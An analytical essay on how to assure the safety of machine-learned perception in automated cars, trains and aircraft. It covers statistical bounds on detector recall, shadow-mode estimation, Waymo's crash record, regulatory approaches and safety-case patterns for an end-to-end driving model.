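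The supplier's 99.5% could mean the share of road encounters of a kind the test covers, or the probability that the whole dataset is representative. Nobody counted anything to obtain it, but it has a large effect on the result. If the supplier had written 95%, the same calculation would give an adjusted recall of 94.3%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes uncertainty that statistics can express from uncertainty about whether the evidence is valid or complete. The supplier's assertion is of the second kind, even though it is written as a percentage.

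Suppose the 99.5% is the share of encounters that the test represents, and the network misses everything in the rest. With 95% confidence in the test and the label check together, the miss rate is at most the sum of 0.57% from the test, 0.87% from wrong labels and 0.5% from encounters the test does not represent. Recall is then at least 98.06%, which meets the target that the discounted result failed to meet. This bound is easier to defend because each term has a definite meaning, but it still depends on a figure from the supplier that someone would have to verify.

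Herd and Burton give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs. The lower limit on its recall is 95.6% from the test alone, and 94% after a discount for poorly calibrated scores. It is hard to see why calibration should matter here, because the test counts right and wrong answers, and the count is the same whether or not the network's scores are calibrated. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further empirical work has to show how well the discounts capture the real statistical uncertainty. Researchers could apply the method to many old test results, measure each recall again with better labels and fresh road data, and count how often the new value falls within the calculated limits.

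*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a whole safety case. Evidence from separate sources is added together, so two tests of 1,000 images count as one test of 2,000. If the tests share their images, an averaging rule avoids counting them twice. However, "separate" means only that the sources do not overlap, so two collections of summer images can count as independent even though neither contains winter images.

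Each step of the argument also needs an opinion on how likely the parent claim is if the subclaim holds, and how likely it is if the subclaim does not. These opinions estimate the gap in an inductive step. Rushby argued that writers cannot make such estimates, but the method at least requires them to state and justify the ones they use. A robustness proof is harder to include because it is not a ratio of passes to failures on the road. Herd and Burton suggest that such evidence might reduce the uncertainty in a test result, but do not say by how much.

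### Confirmation measures

Assurance 2.0, the approach of Bloomfield and Rushby, weighs the evidence at each leaf and then treats an accepted claim as settled, so the main argument does not carry a number upwards. To weigh evidence E for a claim C, an assessor can use a *confirmation measure*, such as one associated with I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. This separates the strength of the evidence from the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who was 99% sure before a worthless test will still be 99% sure after it, but the measure will be zero.

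Suppose the motorway detector completes 3,000 encounters without a miss. The probability of this result is about 0.98 if the detector misses eight vehicles in a million, which is the limit, and 0.05 if it misses one in 1,000, a ratio of about 20. If the alternative is a detector that misses 16 in a million, twice the limit, the ratio is only 1.02. The test is therefore strong evidence against a very bad detector but almost no evidence against a slightly bad one, so an assessor who reports a confirmation measure has to say what "not C" includes. There is no general threshold for how large the measure must be.

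Assurance 2.0 also requires the team to look for defeaters and either resolve them or accept them as residual doubts. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the developers of Assurance 2.0 hold that confidence cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement, but they allow a probability for the whole case as a supplement. The simplest way to calculate it is to add up the doubts about each part of the case, which gives an upper limit on the total doubt even if the doubts are related.

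Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and 95% confidence in its main claim required 99.3% confidence in each. For a case with 500 components, the same calculation gives 99.99%. The result is pessimistic because a system may be safe even if part of the argument for it is wrong. Confidence in the main claim would also be higher if several independent arguments supported it.

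### What practitioners do

Engineers who write real safety cases rarely use numerical methods to assess confidence. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, and only two had applied such a method to a real system. Thirteen viewed these methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

One reason for the distrust is that nobody knows whether the methods work. Diemert and colleagues cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who tried to reproduce the examples in papers on numerical methods and mostly failed or got implausible results. *Certus* (2025) adds that experts may weigh the same evidence differently, and that it is hard to say whether a confidence of 0.93 is acceptable. The methods also take a lot of work. One requires four numbers for each leaf and at least three for each step, so a case with 500 nodes could need more than 1,000 judgements. Some interviewees thought an unfounded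 number was worse than no number, because managers might trust it.

Peer review and the search for defeaters are much more common, but they have problems too. One organisation that began to look for defeaters found about 25 problems that it had overlooked in its earlier safety cases, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. This suggests that looking for defeaters is useful, but also that years of ordinary review had missed a lot. Interviewees complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

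A method used to count wildlife might estimate how many defeaters a safety case has, including those nobody has found. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If every defeater were equally easy to find, there would be about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 in all, of which the teams have found 25. The true number is probably higher, because some defeaters are harder to find and both teams will tend to miss them. Independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs for a similar reason. Researchers could test the method on old safety cases whose faults later became known.

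### Evidence that survives retraining

An assessor accepts the safety claim for one version of the network. If the company retrains the network without updating the document, the claim is about a component that is no longer in the car. But the team does not have to start again, because some of its evidence is about the data, the car or the road rather than the network.

| Evidence | After retraining |
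|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and the errors the car can tolerate | Still valid if the car and its operating domain are unchanged |
| Label audit | Still valid if the labels and the labelling guide are unchanged |
| Comparison of test data with road conditions | Still valid until traffic, the camera or the operating domain changes |
| Recorded encounters | Reusable, but the team must run the new network on them |
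| Recall and lengths of missed runs | Must be measured again |
| Robustness proofs | Must be repeated |
| Thresholds for monitors and conformal ranges | Must be recalculated, possibly with the same images |
| How often a monitor or second sensor catches the detector's misses | Must be measured again, because the new network may miss different vehicles |
| Crash record of the fleet | Applies to the old version |

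If a new kind of vehicle becomes common, the old comparison of the recordings with road conditions is out of date, even if the network hasn't changed. A new camera may also make the recordings unrepresentative.

Conservative Bayesian inference can give a new version partial credit for tests of the old one, but the assessor needs a reason to believe that the new version is at least as good. A direct comparison could provide one, because

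P(new network misses) ≤ P(old network misses) + P(old network detects and new network misses)

The team can find candidates for the last term by running both networks on unlabelled recordings. Annotators then check only the encounters in which the old network reported a vehicle and the new one did not. If earlier tests support a limit of five misses in a million for the old network, the new one may add three in a million. By the 3/p rule, supporting that limit requires a million representative encounters without a confirmed new miss. This takes many recordings, but far fewer labels than a fresh test of the same size.

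Between updates, engineers can watch *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a traffic-cone detector. Its indicator records a violation when the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones in a frame.

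In its original test, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In an ordinary Bayesian update, another ten misses would lower its expected recall only from 95.6% to 95.2%, and would even reduce the uncertainty. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately move belief directly to disbelief after a violation instead. This is a sensible way to raise an alarm quickly, but the resulting number no longer estimates how likely the claim is to be true. The demonstration also takes the cones' true positions from the CARLA simulator, and a car on a real road has no such source.

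### Shadow mode and CUBICS

Before relying on a new network, a company can run it in ordinary cars in *shadow mode*, where the network processes live camera images and the car records its outputs without using them to drive. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to turn these records into reliability estimates that distinguish between conditions.

CUBICS divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind. For each situation, it counts the component's successes and failures and uses them to update an opinion in subjective logic. It also estimates how often each situation occurs. The overall estimate is an average over the situations, weighted by these frequencies. After retraining, the frequencies would still be useful, but the success and failure counts would describe the old network.

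The car's estimate of its situation may be uncertain. If it gives clear air a probability of 0.8 and fog 0.2, CUBICS adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear air and 0.2 to the count for fog after a failure. This can hide a dangerous condition, because the update does not use the failure itself as evidence of fog. Suppose that these probabilities are correct for a large set of frames, and that the detector fails in 1% of the clear ones and 50% of the foggy ones. It then fails in 10.8% of all the frames, and CUBICS assigns both conditions a failure rate of 10.8%, however many such frames it receives.

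Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on 5,000 simulated events in eight situations with known failure rates, and its estimates approached the true rates. The program was given the situation for each event, so this did not test how it divides evidence between situations. They then applied CUBICS to YOLOv12, an object detector, using 10,000 labelled validation images from BDD100K, a collection of American road scenes. The results for people follow.

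| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The breakdown is useful because it shows the poor result in fog and the lack of data there, which the overall figure hides. An engineer could then exclude fog at dawn from the operating domain or collect more images of it. The weighted average was also 65.3%, as expected if the weights come from the same images, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple total. Herd and colleagues consider this wider range better calibrated, but they did not test on new data whether it contains the true recall as often as it should.

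They also moved some of the clear-day evidence into other situations, to imitate errors in recognising the weather. They concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce falsely precise results, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day evidence is wrongly counted as fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there rises from 25% to 51%. At 10%, it rises to 63% and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.004, so a wrong estimate appears well supported.

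Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so most situations will have little data. CUBICS counts every miss equally, whether the person is near or far. It also treats the failure rate in a situation as constant and never discounts old evidence, so a long good record could hide a recent decline. The method does not cover situations that nobody listed.

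### Ground truth on the road

CUBICS requires knowing whether each output was right. The evaluation checked outputs against the BDD100K labels, but a car in shadow mode records only what its sensors and networks produced. If the network classifies a lane as empty, the record does not show whether the lane was empty.

Engineers can sometimes work out afterwards what was on the road. A stopped vehicle that the detector reports at 40 metres was presumably also there at 100 metres, so later frames can provide labels for earlier ones. If the driver braked hard when the detector reported nothing, an annotator can look at the recording. Engineers can also check the camera's detections against lidar data. But later frames do not help if the detector never reports the vehicle, drivers do not brake for a vehicle they overlook, and the lidar may fail in the same road spray as the camera.

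Such omissions make the detector seem safer than it is. Suppose the detector misses 12 vehicles in a million encounters and the lidar overlooks half of these. The log then shows only six misses, so the detector appears to meet the limit of eight. More driving would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

To correct the figure, engineers would need to know what share of the detector's misses their checks find. They could measure this share using the independent record, from roadside sensors or staged encounters, that would also show how often redundant sensors fail together. They would have to measure it separately for different conditions, and again after retraining, because the retrained network may miss vehicles that the checks are less likely to find.

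## Whether claims about the component are needed at all

Keeping a leaf claim current after every retraining takes so much work that a company might ask whether its safety case needs the claim. A detector's errors matter only if they change what the car does. Many don't, because the tracker keeps following the object through missed detections, another sensor detects it, or it is not in the car's way. On this view, an assessor should judge the whole car and leave perception to the engineers.

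### The case for judging only the whole car

A claim about crashes avoids several of the problems that make a claim about a detector hard to support. Nobody has to decide which runs of missed frames are hazardous, or find a reference more accurate than human labels, because a collision is usually obvious. The claim also doesn't have to assume that a camera and a lidar fail independently, since the crash count includes every joint failure that ended in a crash.

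The argument has become stronger as driverless fleets have grown, because they have now driven enough miles for their crash records to be informative. Driving systems have also changed, and some newer ones consist of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, an approach called end-to-end driving. Such a network may contain no separate detector whose output could be compared with the ground truth.

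### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals exclude uncertainty in the human crash rate, which is small because people drove billions of miles in those areas.

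| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first row depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report lists it as serious, and marks the severity "unknown" until it has the report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. Gaps in the human data probably make Waymo's reductions look smaller than they are. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but makes no such correction in the other two rows. Differences in the time of day that Waymo and humans drive could bias the comparison in either direction. According to *Do time of day and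 day of week matter*, human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's comparison does not adjust for this.

Comparing injuries also favours driverless cars because they are often empty when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes in the reports that American operators must file with NHTSA. Among the crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. The figure was 44% for driverless crashes with somebody in the car, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain the second row of the table, however, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

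Independent evidence also suggests that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the interval around that 68% is roughly 59% to 75%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims, which do not depend on anyone's reading of crash reports. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, that study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

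This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on the streets where they have driven. An assessor would be wrong to reject it on the grounds that nobody had established the recall of the cars' detectors.

The crash reports contain some evidence about the motorway detector's task. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, with a 95% interval of 5 to 23. Human drivers do both equally often. A car that frequently overlooked stopped vehicles would be very unlikely to have this record. Jang warns that the ratio would be misleadingly low if the driverless cars braked abruptly and caused others to hit them, but there is no sign of this in the data.

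### What a crash record leaves open

A crash record exists only after cars have driven without a human driver. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, and treats the crash data as a later check. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) concludes that confidence in very high dependability must come partly from sources other than safe operation. Companies usually start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a mistake, but the first few cars still need a safety argument.

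Testers can examine a whole car before release, in simulation and on a track. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A test like this can quickly show that a system is dangerous, but showing that one is safe takes far more driving. Most of that driving is simulated, so the simulator must reproduce the rare images on which perception fails.

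Severe crashes are too rare for an early crash record to provide much evidence about them. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, a 100% reduction from the roughly 1.9 expected of average human drivers. But average human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time by luck. Even Waymo's whole record is slightly too short to assess fatalities, because showing that its cars match the national rate would take 275 million miles without a death. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

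Waymo's rate of injury crashes lay between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate varied from 1.95 to 6.71. This weakens another objection from critics, that a record from one city proves little about the next. But none of these areas gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, so it provides no direct evidence about a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies in any city, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

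Software changes are a more serious difficulty, because Waymo's totals combine all its releases. Waymo (2026) put its mileage at more than 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. Average human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so a release as dangerous as an average human driver would stand out within a quarter. Injury counts would also reveal a release that was worse in general, but probably not a new fault that caused only one or two severe crashes, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry.

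Component claims have a practical advantage, because engineers can test a detector on old recordings. They cannot test a whole car this way, because as soon as the new version brakes or steers differently, the recording no longer shows what its camera would see. A whole-car claim is easier to specify and its ground truth is easier to establish, but it still needs representative driving, a large enough sample and a reason to think the result will still hold after the next update.

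### What the rules for cars require

Under European law, approval depends mainly on the vehicle as a whole. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses how Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's first framework for approving automated driving systems, deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. The regulation limits approval to a stated operating domain. Its scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves rather than the workings of particular components. It also relies on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicles are on the market. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

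The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, their entire record is about 18 million hours, well short of the 30 million needed to demonstrate that rate. A manufacturer seeking its first approval has no comparable record, so most of its argument must rest on other evidence, some of which will probably concern perception.

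In 2026, members of the United Nations agreed on future approval rules for driverless cars. The headline of *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a report in the German trade publication Autohaus, gives the standard as "at least as safe as a human", and the report describes the demands on driving ability as modest. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

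The British government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles for consultation in 2026. According to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, the draft covers behaviour such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. This request matters for perception because a principle that the car must respond to hazards does not specify how many encounters a manufacturer should test, or whether simulated ones count.

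ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, addresses the learned component. Such a specification is less formal than a full international standard. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, summarise its subject as unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI element. The specification adds to the existing car standards and gives general guidance on designing systems around such elements. It is compatible with rules about the whole vehicle, because those rules set the top claim of a safety case and ISO/PAS 8800 helps engineers argue for the claims below it.

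### Aircraft and trains

Aviation has no fleet whose record would show how often a learned runway detector causes accidents, and nobody would let an airline build up that record by trial and error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore proposed requirements for the learned component itself. Under what it calls *learning assurance*, applicants have to show that they found and corrected errors in the data and the training process. They also have to show that the model is robust and generalises to new inputs, but proofs and tests can so far only partly support these claims.

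ARP6983/ED-324, a joint aerospace standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, is meant to set out a process for developing and certifying products that use AI. Publication was planned for the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found in January 2025 that the standard had not appeared. Thomas and Conrad also describe an alternative to detailed objectives, in which applicants argue that a product has three "overarching properties": intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, these mean that the specified behaviour is what people need, the product does what is specified, and anything else it does is harmless. For a runway detector, the first two still raise the problem of specifying what a runway looks like.

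Railways want learned obstacle detection so that trains can run without drivers on open lines. The main rail software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI but gives no guidance on using it. European rules allow three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and Thomas and Conrad explain why each is difficult here. Engineers can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for learned components in critical roles. They can compare the system with an existing one, but driverless metros are a poor reference because they run on protected tracks. They can also estimate the risk explicitly, but published analyses differ on how reliable the detector has to be.

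A human train driver is another possible reference, but an ambiguous one. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours gives a demanding target for the detector. Accident data suggest a much easier one, since drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. But that figure depends both on whether the driver sees the obstacle and on what the driver can do after seeing it. A detector that merely matched it might miss obstacles the train could have stopped for.

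The research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. By the 3/p rule, about 300 representative encounters without a miss would support this, compared with 375,000 for the motorway detector. On a railway, the component claim may therefore be much easier to support than a claim about collisions, which are too rare to count in a trial. But it is hard to make the 300 encounters representative of fallen trees, vehicles and people in all weathers. Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the operating domain into many small domains, with requirements and tests for each. If the 1% had to hold separately in each of 1,000 small domains, the number of encounters needed would rise to about 300,000.

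They also point out that code coverage, the share of the code that tests execute, does not help. Rail, car and aircraft standards use it to measure how thoroughly software has been tested, but a network's code is so simple in structure that a single image can execute most of it, whatever the network has learned.

### The safety case for SimLingo

End-to-end driving seems to remove the need for a separate perception component. The simulated driver SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and produces driving actions and a commentary. Yu and colleagues built their safety-case patterns around the danger that a passenger tells the car to do something unsafe, which older driving systems do not have. One pattern is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as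 changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

But the perception claim is still in the safety case. The first of the five functions in the hazard analysis is that SimLingo processes its camera input properly. This becomes a separate goal, about as broad as "Sensor has property P". The two patterns do not expand it, and Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work.

The goals about instructions also depend on perception. Whether "change lanes" is a dangerous instruction depends on whether another car is alongside, and a network that does not detect that car has no basis for rejecting the instruction. The claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions can therefore be true only if it detects whatever makes them dangerous.

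The procedure searches SimLingo's documentation for suitable evidence to support each leaf goal and attaches it. It has no step for handling a goal that the documents fail to support, or for judging whether the evidence is strong enough. Yu and colleagues mention that systems of this type do well on the CARLA Leaderboard, which scores simulated drives, but that is evidence about the whole system and applies only to the simulator. The patterns are useful for finding hazards that come from instructions, but they do not show how to support a perception claim without a perception component.

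A safety claim can describe the behaviour of the whole car rather than that of a component. For an end-to-end car on the motorway, the claim could be that the car starts to brake at least 65 metres before a stopped vehicle in all but nine in a million encounters. This replaces the separate claims about missed vehicles and late braking, which allowed eight failures and one failure per million encounters respectively. Testers need to know only where the vehicle stood and when the car began to brake, but they would still need about 333,000 representative encounters without a failure.

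Researchers could also show the network the same simulated scene with and without the stopped vehicle. If its actions are the same in both, it did not respond to the vehicle, even if it slowed down for another reason. The same comparison with a car in the next lane would test whether SimLingo rejects an instruction because of that car. To use such results in a safety case, researchers would also have to run the paired scenes on a track and check whether the network fails to respond to the same vehicles there as in the simulator.
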